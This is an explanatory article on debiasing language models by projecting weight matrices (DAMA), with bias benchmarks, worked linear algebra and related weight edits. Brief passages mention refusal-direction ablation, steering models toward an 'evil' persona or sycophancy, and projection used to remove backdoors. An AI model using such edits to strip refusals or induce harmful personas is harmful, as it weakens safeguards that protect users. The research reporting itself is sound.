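# Removing Bias from Language Models by Projecting Their Weight Matrices

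## How language models carry stereotypes, and how bias is measured

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. After the prompt "The lifeguard laughed because", Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, released in 2023, gives "he" a probability of 26% and "she" 11%. After "The nurse laughed because", it gives "she" 39% and "he" 4%. *Debiasing Algorithm Through Model Adaptation* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2023) reports these figures and presents a method for narrowing such gaps. Neither prompt states anyone's gender, and neither job title implies one by definition. Researchers use the word "bias" for a systematic link like this between a social group and something that does not depend on it. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) gives the example of a model that evaluates CVs, which could unfairly disadvantage applicants whose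 gender does not fit the stereotype of their profession.

The 2023 method, DAMA (Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation), edits the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. It multiplies each of a few weight matrices once by a projection, a matrix that removes chosen directions from the original matrix's output. If those directions carry the link between occupations and gender, the edited layers stop passing it on. Each new matrix has the same shape as the old one, so the model keeps its architecture, its parameter count and the amount of computation it needs per answer. The change is permanent and requires no retraining, filter or extra instruction. It does require access to the weights, which the developer and anyone who downloads an open model have, but a customer who reaches a model only through a company's servers does not.

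### The parts of a transformer that matter here

LLaMA, like most current language models, is a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. In LLaMA 7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through a stack of 32 blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector for each token the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

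Each block holds an attention layer, which moves information from one token's stream to another's, and a feed-forward layer, which processes every token separately. If $h^{l}$ is a token's stream after block $l$, and $a^{l}$ and $m^{l}$ are what the attention and feed-forward layers of that block write, then

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}.$$

After the last block, the model converts the final token's stream into a probability for each possible next token. In the lifeguard prompt, the final token is "because", so the word "lifeguard" can affect the pronoun only through information that attention carries to that position.

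Because each layer adds its output to the stream, deleting a direction from one layer's output removes only that layer's contribution along the direction. Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the stream persists unless a later layer actively deletes it, so what other layers have added along that direction remains.

The feed-forward layer does its work in two steps. For an input vector $x$,

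$$k = \sigma(W_1 x), \qquad v = W_2 k,$$

where $W_1$ maps the input to a longer vector, typically four times as long, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry. $W_2$ is the output matrix, which maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. The version of the formula in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also has a fixed vector after each multiplication. Machine learning calls that vector a "bias" too, an unrelated sense of the word; "additive constant" avoids the confusion.

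Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed an influential account of these layers in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, in which each row of $W_1$ detects a pattern in the text and the matching column of $W_2$ holds what the layer outputs when that pattern appears. To test the rows, they sampled 160 from a 16-layer model, found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every row, from text ending in "substitutes" to passages about television shows. To test the columns, the researchers translated each one into a prediction of the next word and compared it with the word that actually followed the text that most strongly activated the matching row. The two almost never matched in the lower layers. From the eleventh layer up, the match rate rose to 3.5%,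 which is low but thousands of times the 0.0004% expected by chance.

A single column seldom determines a prediction. A typical input activated hundreds of columns per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every individual column. This is a reason to edit directions across the whole output matrix instead of searching for a few biased columns.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the output matrix in this collective way. The key is the entire vector $k$ that enters the matrix, and the value is the entire vector $v$ that comes out. (These are unrelated to the "keys" and "values" in attention layers.) Any matrix can approximately store a set of such pairs by mapping each key close to its value. DAMA uses the terms in the same way. After "The lifeguard laughed because", the key is the vector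 that reaches the output matrix at "because", and the value is what the layer then adds to the stream, which may include a push towards "he". Editing the output matrix changes the value but not the key.

*MuEdit* (2026) still uses this reading to edit facts, and notes that it also holds for gated feed-forward layers, which compute $k$ with a different formula but keep $v = W_2 k$. LLaMA uses gated layers. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews the probing and editing studies that followed Geva and colleagues, and finds strong evidence that feed-forward layers store facts. This evidence is about facts such as which city the Space Needle is in, so separate evidence is needed to tell whether stereotypes are stored in the same layers.

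### Stereotypical and factual signals

The words "king" and "nurse" both affect which pronouns a language model predicts. "King" is a factual signal because a king is male by definition, so a model that completes "The king laughed because" should give "he" a high probability. "Nurse" is a stereotypical signal because it suggests a woman only through social expectation. A factual signal can also come from the surrounding text, as when a user has told a chatbot which pronouns to use.

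Removing all gender information from a language model would damage it. Limisiewicz and colleagues give two examples. A model cannot say who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize without some representation of gender. It also needs one to translate "doctor" into German, where it must choose between "der Arzt" for a man and "die Ärztin" for a woman.

Stereotypical associations can also be informative. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses US labour statistics in which 90% of nurses are women, so "she" is a good guess for a nurse about whom nothing else is known. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, grant that such statistics could be useful in particular applications, but recommend erring on the side of neutrality because using them can amplify bias. Suppose two web pages by computer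 science students differ only in the names John and Mary. A search engine that associates programming with men may rank John's page higher, which makes the few women in the field harder to find and helps keep their numbers low.

Telling the two signals apart is partly a matter of judgement. Bolukbasi and colleagues had to list words that are gendered by definition, and they mention "rabbi" and "nursing" as unclear cases. Some congregations have female rabbis, and "nursing" can mean either a gender-neutral profession or breastfeeding.

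### Measuring bias in next-word predictions

To measure the two signals separately, Limisiewicz and colleagues fill prompt templates like the lifeguard one with many professions. They dropped templates whose verb already tilts the pronoun: "yelled because" and "was promoted because", for example, drew far more male pronouns whatever the profession. For each remaining prompt they compute

$$y = P(\text{he}) - P(\text{she}),$$

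which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when "he" is likelier. Each profession also has two scores from the annotations of Bolukbasi and colleagues, a stereotypical score $x_s$ and a factual score $x_f$, both on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male). They then fit a linear regression across all the prompts:

$$y = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b.$$

The coefficient $a_s$ measures how strongly stereotypes affect the prediction. It is how much $y$ rises when the stereotypical score increases by one and the factual score stays the same. The coefficient $a_f$ does the same for factual gender. The intercept $b$ is the lead of "he" over "she" for a word with no stereotypical or factual gender connotation. A good edit brings $a_s$ and $b$ close to zero and leaves $a_f$ unchanged.

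The lifeguard shows how the pieces fit together. Its factual score is 0 and its stereotypical score 0.6. For the unedited LLaMA 7B the fitted coefficients are $a_s = 0.235$, $a_f = 0.320$ and $b = 0.072$, so the regression predicts

$$y = 0.235 \times 0.6 + 0.320 \times 0 + 0.072 = 0.213.$$

About two thirds of that comes from the stereotype and the rest from the model's general bias towards "he". The actual figure for "The lifeguard laughed because" is 0.26 − 0.11 = 0.15. An error of that size is not surprising, since the regression explains only about half of the variation across prompts.

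A simple average of $y$ would be a poor substitute for the regression, because the values for a male-leaning word like "lifeguard" and a female-leaning word like "nurse" would partly cancel out. The regression also has a weakness, because $y$ is a difference between probabilities and shrinks when both pronouns become less likely, even if one stays twice as likely as the other. For example, probabilities of 20% and 10% give a difference of 0.10, while 2% and 1% give 0.01.

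### WinoBias, StereoSet and perplexity

Pronoun prompts test one narrow behaviour, so studies of DAMA add two older benchmarks. WinoBias, by Zhao and colleagues, tests coreference, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Its 3,160 sentences use 40 occupations, ranging from carpenter (2% women in the labour statistics) to secretary (95%). Each sentence mentions two people by role and uses a pronoun for one of them, as in "The nurse notified the patient that his shift would be ending in an hour." The shift must be the nurse's, whatever the pronoun's gender. This sentence is anti-stereotypical because the right answer links a male pronoun to a mostly female job; with "her" it would be pro-stereotypical. Some sentences, like this one, require knowledge of the world, while others can be solved from the grammar alone.

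To run the test on a model that only predicts the next word, Limisiewicz and colleagues append a phrase such as "'His' refers to the" and look at what follows. For the nurse sentence, LLaMA 7B gives 41% to "patient" and 25% to the first piece of "nurse", so it gets the answer wrong. Three numbers summarise the results:

- Accuracy is the share of pronouns that the model links to the right person.
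- $\Delta S$ is accuracy on pro-stereotypical sentences minus accuracy on anti-stereotypical ones. A model that gets 80% of the former right and 50% of the latter has a $\Delta S$ of 30 percentage points.
- $\Delta G$ is accuracy on sentences with male pronouns minus accuracy on sentences with female pronouns.

$\Delta S$ has to be read alongside accuracy, because it can fall when a model gets worse at the easy, pro-stereotypical half. Zhao and colleagues add that failing the test shows that a system is biased, but passing does not rule bias out.

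StereoSet, by Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), covers gender, profession, race and religion with 16,995 test items that US crowd workers wrote. Five other workers checked each item, and it stayed in only if at least three agreed on its labels. The evaluation of DAMA uses 765 fill-in-the-blank sentences about gender. In "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (meaningless). The language modelling score, *lms*, is the percentage of cases in which the model gives a meaningful option a higher probability than the meaningless one. The stereotype score, *ss*, is the percentage in which the stereotype beats the anti-stereotype, and 50 is ideal. A combined score rewards doing well on both:

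$$icat = lms \times \frac{\min(ss,\ 100 - ss)}{50}.$$

A perfect model has an *lms* of 100, an *ss* of 50 and an *icat* of 100. Random guessing scores 50 on all three, and a model that always favours the stereotype gets an *icat* of 0 however fluent it is. With an *lms* of 95 and an *ss* of 70, the *icat* is 95 × 30 / 50 = 57. Since *ss* measures how often a model favours the stereotype but not how strongly, a model could reach the ideal 50 by leaning heavily towards the stereotype in half of the sentences and heavily against it in the others.

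StereoSet remains in use. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) starts from it but notes that it measures stereotypes without locating them inside the model. Anyone editing a model to remove stereotypes also needs to locate them.

The standard check for damage to a model's general ability is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token of a real text. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 20 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a uniform choice among 20 tokens. Limisiewicz and colleagues compute it on Wikipedia articles. Perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, such as a model before and after an edit.

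*FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) sorts bias measures by whether they use a model's internal vectors, the probabilities it assigns or the text it generates. The pronoun regression and StereoSet use probabilities, as does WinoBias the way Limisiewicz and colleagues run it, so none of the three directly tests what a model writes over several paragraphs.

### From word embeddings to weights

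The idea of projecting gender away is older than today's large models. In 2016 many language systems relied on word embeddings, fixed tables with one vector per word. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied a table trained on Google News, with 300 numbers per word. Simple arithmetic on these vectors solved analogies, because the difference between "man" and "woman" was close to the difference between "king" and "queen". It was also close to the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker".

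"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", computed the difference between the vectors in each pair, and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. It then subtracted the part of each word's vector that lay along this direction, except for words that were gendered by definition, so "nurse" lost its gender component but "queen" kept it. A further step adjusted pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally close to both.

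Crowd workers judged 19% of the 150 top-ranked "she–he" analogies to be stereotypes before the change and 6% after it. The original table completed the analogy "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the edited table completed it with "physician". Scores on standard tests of embedding quality barely changed. The effect on associations between neutral words was harder to assess because Bolukbasi and colleagues had no ground truth to measure them against. "Receptionist", for instance, had been closer to "softball" than to "football", apparently because "receptionist" and "softball" are both associated with women. Such associations seemed to weaken after the change.

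Their method depends on a list of words to leave alone, which is possible when each word has one fixed vector. In a transformer, the vector for "nurse" changes with the sentence and can encode both the stereotype and a stated fact about the person. Later researchers still applied projection inside the model. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues cite a 2020 method by Liang and colleagues that projects a model's hidden representations, the vectors it computes while processing text, onto a subspace meant to be free of bias. This adds a step each time the model runs, which DAMA avoids. Multiplying a vector by one matrix and then another gives the same result as multiplying it by their product, so Limisiewicz and colleagues could multiply the projection into the output matrix once and store only the result.

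## What a projection does to a weight matrix

An orthogonal projection deletes the part of a vector that lies along a chosen direction and keeps the perpendicular rest. Let $W$ be the output matrix of a feed-forward layer (the $W_2$ of the earlier formulas), $k$ the key that enters it and $y = Wk$ the value it writes. The letter $v$ now stands for the bias direction, as a vector of length 1. The number $v^\top y$ measures how far $y$ extends along $v$, and $v(v^\top y)$ is the part of $y$ that lies along it. Subtracting that part gives

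$$y - v(v^\top y) = (I - vv^\top)\,y,$$

so the projection matrix, or projector, is

$$P = I - vv^\top.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and $vv^\top$ is the square matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $v_i v_j$.

Applying $P$ a second time changes nothing, because the first application leaves nothing along $v$ to delete. In symbols, since $v^\top v = 1$,

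$$P^2 = I - 2vv^\top + v(v^\top v)v^\top = I - vv^\top = P.$$

The formula removes the component along $v$ only if $v$ has length 1. If $v$ were twice as long, the formula would subtract four times that component and leave −3 times the original.

The edit replaces $W$ with $W' = PW$. If $W$ is $d \times m$, then $P$ is $d \times d$ and $W'$ is also $d \times m$, so it fits where $W$ was. Equivalently, $W' = W - v(v^\top W)$, so each column of $W$ loses its component along $v$.

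The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. The projection $P$ has rank $d-1$, and every output of $PW$ is perpendicular to $v$, so the rank of $PW$ is at most $d-1$. If $W$ has rank $d$, the projection lowers the rank by exactly one.

### A worked example

Take a toy layer whose keys have two numbers and whose outputs have three, with the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$:

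$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 & 0 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
PW = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -1 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row of $PW$ is half the first row of $W$ minus half the second, which is $(1, 0) - (0, 0.5) = (1, -0.5)$. The second row is the negative of this, and the third row does not change. The first two outputs of the edited layer therefore always add to zero, so its output has no component along $(1, 1, 0)$.

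For the key $(1, 2)$, the original matrix gives $(2, 2, 3)$ and the edited one gives $(0, 0, 3)$. For the key $(1, -2)$, both give $(2, -2, -1)$. The edit affects only the first key because it removes only what the layer writes along $v$. Multiplying the row vector $v^\top W = (2, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ by a key gives that amount, $(2k_1 + k_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which is $4/\sqrt{2}$ for the first key and zero for the second. The edit leaves the output unchanged for any key with $2k_1 + k_2 = 0$. How close the keys of ordinary text come to meeting such a condition is an empirical question.

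Deleting a direction is different from setting individual numbers to zero. For example, the key $(1, 0)$ gives $(2, 0, 1)$ before the edit and $(1, -1, 1)$ after it, so the second number changes from 0 to $-1$.

In this example, the edit leaves the rank of $W$ at 2, because the outputs of $W$ fill a plane that does not contain $v$, and the edit projects that plane onto another plane, perpendicular to $v$. A real output matrix has more columns than rows, and its outputs usually span the whole stream, so the edit lowers its rank.

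### Removing several directions at once

A bias subspace can have more than one dimension. If the columns of a matrix $B$ are independent directions that span it, the projector is

$$P = I - B(B^\top B)^{-1}B^\top.$$

With a single column of length 1, this reduces to $I - vv^\top$. The middle factor corrects for columns that are not perpendicular. Suppose the two directions are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, and the vector is $(0, 1, 0)$. Deleting the first direction changes nothing, and then deleting the second gives $(-0.5, 0.5, 0)$, which now has a component along the first direction. The joint formula deletes the plane that the two directions span and gives $(0, 0, 0)$.

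As before, applying $P$ a second time changes nothing. Multiplying $B(B^\top B)^{-1}B^\top$ by itself cancels $B^\top B$ with its inverse and leaves the same matrix. If $B$ has $c$ columns, $P$ has rank $d - c$.

Limisiewicz and colleagues use this formula in DAMA. For LLaMA 7B, they remove 256 directions from the 4,096-dimensional output of each edited layer, so at most 3,840 independent directions remain. When the columns of $B$ are perpendicular and have length 1, $B^\top B$ is the identity and the formula simplifies to $I - BB^\top$. *Beyond Attribute-Centric Fairness* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies this shorter form to the weights of models that handle both text and images. All of these projections are orthogonal. An oblique projection also satisfies $P^2 = P$, but the subspace it deletes is not perpendicular to the one it keeps, so it moves vectors differently.

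### Editing the weights is editing the layer's output

For every key $k$,

$$(PW)k = P(Wk).$$

The left side is the output of the edited matrix, and the right side is the output of the original matrix, projected each time the matrix is used. The two sides are equal for any data and however the layer computed $k$, except for rounding error, which arises because models usually store each weight in 16 bits or fewer. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) uses the same equality to move a projection from a model's activations, the vectors it computes while running, into its weights.

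A projection of a model's activations is easier to undo than a projection of its weights. Dawkins, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024), in *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models*, projected the activations of BERT, an older text-classification model, and left its weights unchanged, so an operator can switch the projection off. After a full projection of the weights, nobody can recover the original matrix $W$ from the edited matrix $PW$ alone, because many different matrices give the same $PW$.

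### What stays in the residual stream

The equality covers one layer's output and nothing else. By the earlier formula for the residual stream, the stream's component along $v$ after a block is

$$v^\top h^{l} = v^\top h^{l-1} + v^\top a^{l} + v^\top m^{l}.$$

Projecting the feed-forward output matrix sets only the last term to zero. Ignoring attention, suppose the stream holds $(1, 1, 4)$ when the toy layer receives the key $(1, 2)$. The original layer adds $(2, 2, 3)$, making the stream $(3, 3, 7)$. The edited layer adds $(0, 0, 3)$, making it $(1, 1, 7)$. Projecting the stream itself would have given $(0, 0, 7)$. If the original layer had partly cancelled the stream's component along $v$, the edit would have increased that component.

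To match a projection of the whole stream at every depth, an editor has to project everything that writes to it, using the same $v$ throughout. The list is as follows:

- The token embedding table, which supplies the tokens' original vectors, along with any table of position vectors that the model adds to them. LLaMA has no such position table, because it handles word order inside its attention layers.
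- The output matrix of every attention layer.
- The output matrix of every feed-forward layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has several alternative feed-forward networks in each block, this means the output matrix of every expert.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which uses projection to remove backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off), also starts from the fact that each block writes to the stream twice. LLaMA 7B has 32 blocks, so the list contains 64 output matrices and one embedding table.

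Projecting the weights therefore gives the same result as projecting the stream after each layer. The starting vectors have no component along $v$. Suppose the stream $h$ also has none when it reaches a layer, and the original layer would add $u$. The edited layer adds $Pu$ instead, so the stream becomes $h + Pu$. Projecting the stream after the original layer gives the same vector, since $P(h + u) = h + Pu$. Every later layer then receives the same input in both versions.

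*WAQS* (2026) describes directional ablation, a method that edits every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and credits it to 2024 work by Arditi and colleagues. Its best-known use is to remove the direction associated with a chatbot's refusals. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) finds that, for more general edits, weight changes and activation changes are equivalent only if they extend across the whole model, so its own method intervenes at every layer by default. DAMA edits the feed-forward output matrices in one part of the stack and leaves the attention matrices and the embedding table unchanged. It stops the edited feed-forward layers from adding to the bias subspace, but does not clear that subspace from the residual stream.

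Editing the weights is equivalent to projecting the residual stream only if every layer uses the same direction. Lin and colleagues present their edit as removing bias from the residual stream, but their formula has a separate subspace for each layer. Projecting layer 20's weights does not remove what layers 1 to 19 wrote to layer 20's subspace, except where their own subspaces overlap with it. DAMA also computes a new projection for each layer. Both methods are therefore exactly equivalent to projecting each edited layer's output, which is a weaker operation than projecting the stream.

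### Additive constants and normalisation

A layer with an additive constant $c$ writes $Wk + c$. Projecting only the matrix gives $PWk + c$, so the layer still writes the component of $c$ along $v$ for every token. Replacing $c$ with $Pc$ removes that component. With $c = (1, 1, 1)$, the toy layer's output for the key $(1, 2)$ would be $(1, 1, 4)$ if only the matrix were projected, and $(0, 0, 4)$ if $c$ were projected too.

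Neither LLaMA nor Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-0.8B model has additive constants in its layers, but Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found that some of Qwen's weights act like them. In each of the first three layers, one entry of the weights' input vector barely changes from token to token, so the column that multiplies it contributes nearly the same vector every time. When Syed fine-tuned a small number of weights to help the model finish its reasoning, the training changed mostly these columns. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model gave the same accuracy as editing only those columns. Projecting the output matrix removes $v$ from every column, so these hidden constants need no special step.

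Normalisation is harder to deal with. Modern transformers use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by its own learned number, the gain. LLaMA normalises each layer's input and adds the output matrix's result directly to the stream. Google's Gemma 2 (2024) and Gemma 3 (2025) also normalise each layer's output before adding it to the stream. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises the outputs instead of the inputs. In the Gemma models and OLMo 2, the gains can give a layer's output a component along $v$ even when its output matrix has been projected.

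The gains are one reason a deleted direction can reappear. The output $(2, -2, -1)$ has no component along $v$, which points along $(1, 1, 0)$. With gains of 1, 0.5 and 1, the output becomes a multiple of $(2, -1, -1)$, which does have a component along $v$. An editor can correct for this by instead deleting the direction found by multiplying each entry of $v$ by the matching gain, here $(1, 0.5, 0)$. Any output perpendicular to that direction will be perpendicular to $v$ after the gains have acted.

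The division causes a second problem that no such correction solves. With all gains equal to 1, normalisation turns the original output $(2, 2, 3)$ into about $(0.84, 0.84, 1.26)$ and the edited output $(0, 0, 3)$ into about $(0, 0, 1.73)$. The third number rises by 37%, even though the third entry of $v$ is 0. This happens because the projection shortens the vector and the division scales it back up to the standard length. Projecting after the normalisation would have given $(0, 0, 1.26)$. No replacement for $W$ can produce that result, because with these gains every normalised output has a length of about 1.73.

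BERT's older design normalises the whole residual stream after each addition, so the normalisation gains in every block can reintroduce a component along $v$ after it has been removed. Dawkins and colleagues projected BERT's activations directly, which avoids this problem at the points where they intervened.

The two versions of the edit remain equivalent in models that, like LLaMA, normalise only the input to each layer, because both pass the same stream to the next layer. But if the deletion reduces the stream's norm, normalisation slightly scales up the remaining components in the next layer's input.

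### Multiplying on the left and on the right

$PW$ restricts what a matrix writes. Multiplying on the other side restricts what it reads. If $q$ is a direction of length 1 in the space of keys, then $W(I - qq^\top)$ ignores whatever part of the key lies along $q$. With $q = (1, 0)$, the toy matrix loses its first column:

$$W(I - qq^\top) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

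The key $(1, 2)$ now gives $(0, 2, 2)$, which still has a component along $v$. Right multiplication can block one input pattern that leads to a biased output, but other patterns can produce the same output. Left multiplication blocks that output for every input.

An attention layer has several heads, which work in parallel, and its output matrix has a separate group of columns for each. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) removed a single head from Qwen3.5-0.8B by setting columns 1,536 to 1,791 of one such matrix to zero, which changed 262,144 numbers. This is the same as multiplying the matrix on the right by a diagonal matrix with zeros in those 256 positions and ones elsewhere, which is an orthogonal projection. Another edit in the paper doubled 21 columns of feed-forward output matrices. That is also a right multiplication, with twos on the diagonal for the doubled columns, but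 it is not a projection because applying it twice would quadruple those columns.

Right multiplication is also useful for matrices that read from the residual stream, such as $W_1$. Replacing $W_1$ with $W_1P$ makes a feed-forward layer ignore the stream's component along $v$, whichever earlier layer wrote it, but leaves that component for other layers to read. Leaving normalisation aside, projecting every matrix that reads from the stream, including the one that turns the final stream into next-word probabilities, gives the same predictions as preventing every matrix from writing $v$. The streams in the two cases differ only along $v$, which the projected matrices ignore. Some models, including GPT-2, also use the embedding table as the final matrix, so projecting the table changes both what the model writes at the start and what it reads at the end.

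### Partial strength and steering vectors

An editor can shrink the component along $v$ instead of deleting it. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* gives the general form

$$W' = W - a\,vv^\top W, \qquad 0 < a \le 1.$$

At $a = 1$ this is the projection. At $a = 0.5$ the layer writes half as much along $v$. Repeating a partial edit shrinks the component again, so a partial edit is not a projection. It also does not lower the rank. Anyone who knows $v$ and $a$ can recover the original weights by dividing the component by $1 - a$. Dawkins and colleagues tested a "soft" projection with several gender directions, each with its own strength. A direction's strength was the share of the variation between gender-swapped inputs that it explained, so the edit removed 60% of the component along a direction that explained 60% of the variation.

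Steering is a different operation. Following *SWEET* (2026), it replaces the stream $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where the number $\alpha$ sets the size and sign of the push. Every token gets the same push, whatever its component along $v$ was. A projection subtracts exactly the component that is there, which may be large, small or negative. The toy layer shows the contrast:

| Edit | Output for key (1, 2) | Output for key (1, −2) |
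|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2, 3) | (2, −2, −1) |
| Full projection, $a = 1$ | (0, 0, 3) | (2, −2, −1) |
| Partial projection, $a = 0.5$ | (1, 1, 3) | (2, −2, −1) |
| Adding the steering vector (−2, −2, 0) | (0, 0, 3) | (0, −4, −1) |

The steering vector exactly cancels the first key's component along $v$. The second key had no component along $v$, so the steering vector gives it one in the opposite direction. Similarly, a steering vector that balanced the pronouns after "lifeguard" by pushing away from "he" would also push away from "he" after "nurse", where "she" is already more likely.

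A layer with an additive constant can store a steering vector by adding it to the constant. A layer without one can't do this exactly, because a matrix maps a key of all zeros to an output of all zeros. Syed's nearly constant columns offer an approximation. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, instead add a rank-one matrix, $W' = W + \alpha\, s r^\top$, where $s$ is the steering direction. This adds $\alpha (r^\top k)s$ to the layer's output for a key $k$, so the amount of steering depends on the key. They build $r$ so that the average key is steered in the intended direction, but an individual key can be steered in the opposite direction.

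Ordinary steering and the rank-one edit can differ considerably in effect. Perin and colleagues tried to bring out an "evil" persona in Llama 3.1 8B and had an AI judge score the answers. The unedited model scored 0, the best coherent result from ordinary steering was 14, and the best from the rank-one edit was 63. For sycophancy in Qwen 2.5 7B, the two methods scored nearly the same, with 90.5 for steering and 89.8 for the edit.

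### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

A widely read experiment from November 2026 used a related kind of edit. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without gradient-based training. The small Qwen model often repeats the same reasoning until it runs out of space. Astra changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights, and accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

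Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, set out the algebra. Astra estimated a direction $v$ along which the residual stream shifts when the model is looping, and changed columns $w_j$ of two feed-forward output matrices by the rule

$$w_j \to w_j - \alpha\,(v^\top w_j)\,v.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and every column included, this is the projection $PW$. In Astra's own trials, this version raised accuracy on training problems from about 9% to 33%, while the same kind of edit with a random direction reached 12.5%. Stronger edits did better. Accuracy was 48% at $\alpha = 3$ and 55% in the final version, which used $\alpha = 6$ on 64 columns in each matrix. At that strength, the component of each edited column changes sign and becomes five times as large, so columns that had pushed the model towards looping now push it away. The same setting would be a poor choice for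 removing a stereotype, because it would reverse the association instead of deleting it.

In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) argue that Astra had in effect rediscovered activation steering. The edited layers add a multiple of one fixed direction to the stream, and the multiple is a linear function of the current activations. This follows from the rule above, since the change to each matrix has rank one. However, a program that saw only the layer's output could not compute the multiple. With only 64 columns edited, the multiple depends on 64 particular entries of the key, and two keys that give the same output can differ in those entries. Wang and colleagues kept the direction but replaced Astra's fixed formula for the multiple with a trained vector, which improved the results further.

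## Finding the bias direction

The projection $P = I - vv^\top$ deletes whatever direction $v$ an editor supplies. Models have no labelled bias direction, so researchers estimate one from examples, and their methods define it differently. It may be the typical difference between male and female inputs, the information a classifier uses to predict gender, the direction that makes a model write "he" instead of "she", or the way the male–female difference changes from one job to another. These directions can overlap, but two of them can also be perpendicular, in which case deleting one leaves the other intact.

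### Differences between paired inputs

The oldest definition uses pairs of inputs meant to differ only in gender. Subtracting one input's vector from the other's cancels what the two share and leaves a difference $d_i$ for each pair $i$. Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten pairs because no single pair isolates gender. Some words have other meanings that their counterparts lack. "Man" is also an exclamation and a verb (as in "man the station"), and "grandfather" is a verb in "grandfather a regulation", while "grandmother" has no such use. Each pair also carries its own stereotypes, and limited training text adds noise.

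Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises the ten differences by the direction along which they are longest overall:

$$v = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \sum_i (v^\top d_i)^2.$$

Each later component maximises the same sum among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. In the Google News embeddings, the sum for the first component was much larger than for the others, whereas for ten random vectors it declined gradually from one component to the next.

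Before looking for components, Bolukbasi and colleagues subtract only each pair's midpoint from its two words. This leaves the words at plus and minus half their difference, which preserves the gender difference that the pairs share. Statistical software usually subtracts the average of the data, which would be a mistake with the $d_i$. If every $d_i$ points from the female word to the male one, their average is the shared gender difference that the method is meant to find.

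The direction that gendered word pairs share mixes factual and stereotypical gender. Crowd workers suggested 100 words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and 100 that reflect stereotypes, such as "sewing". Bolukbasi and colleagues then guessed each word's gender from whether its vector was closer to "she" or to "he". They were right for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. The pair "Mary" and "John" did better on stereotypes (87%) than on definitions (75%). Projecting out a direction built from such pairs removes both kinds of gender information, so their method needed a list of words to exempt.

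In a transformer, a word's vector depends on its context, so the pairs have to be whole sentences. *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (Liang et al., 2020) takes naturally occurring sentences that contain a gendered word and swaps in its counterpart, so that "he" becomes "she". A large and varied set of sentences reduced bias more than a few simple templates. Dawkins and colleagues fed a small set of such pairs through BERT and computed the differences at each point where they planned to intervene.

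Most methods of this kind still use PCA and keep a single component, according to Pérez-Peralta and colleagues. Keeping more can make the edit less effective. Dawkins and colleagues compared 32 combinations of settings for an edit that reached back to BERT's eleventh layer. Eight of them fully deleted a second component at that layer and, with other settings equal, reduced bias in BERT's own predictions the least. Weighting each component by the variation it explained avoided this problem. The second component of a small set of differences probably contains a good deal besides gender.

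### What a classifier uses to predict gender

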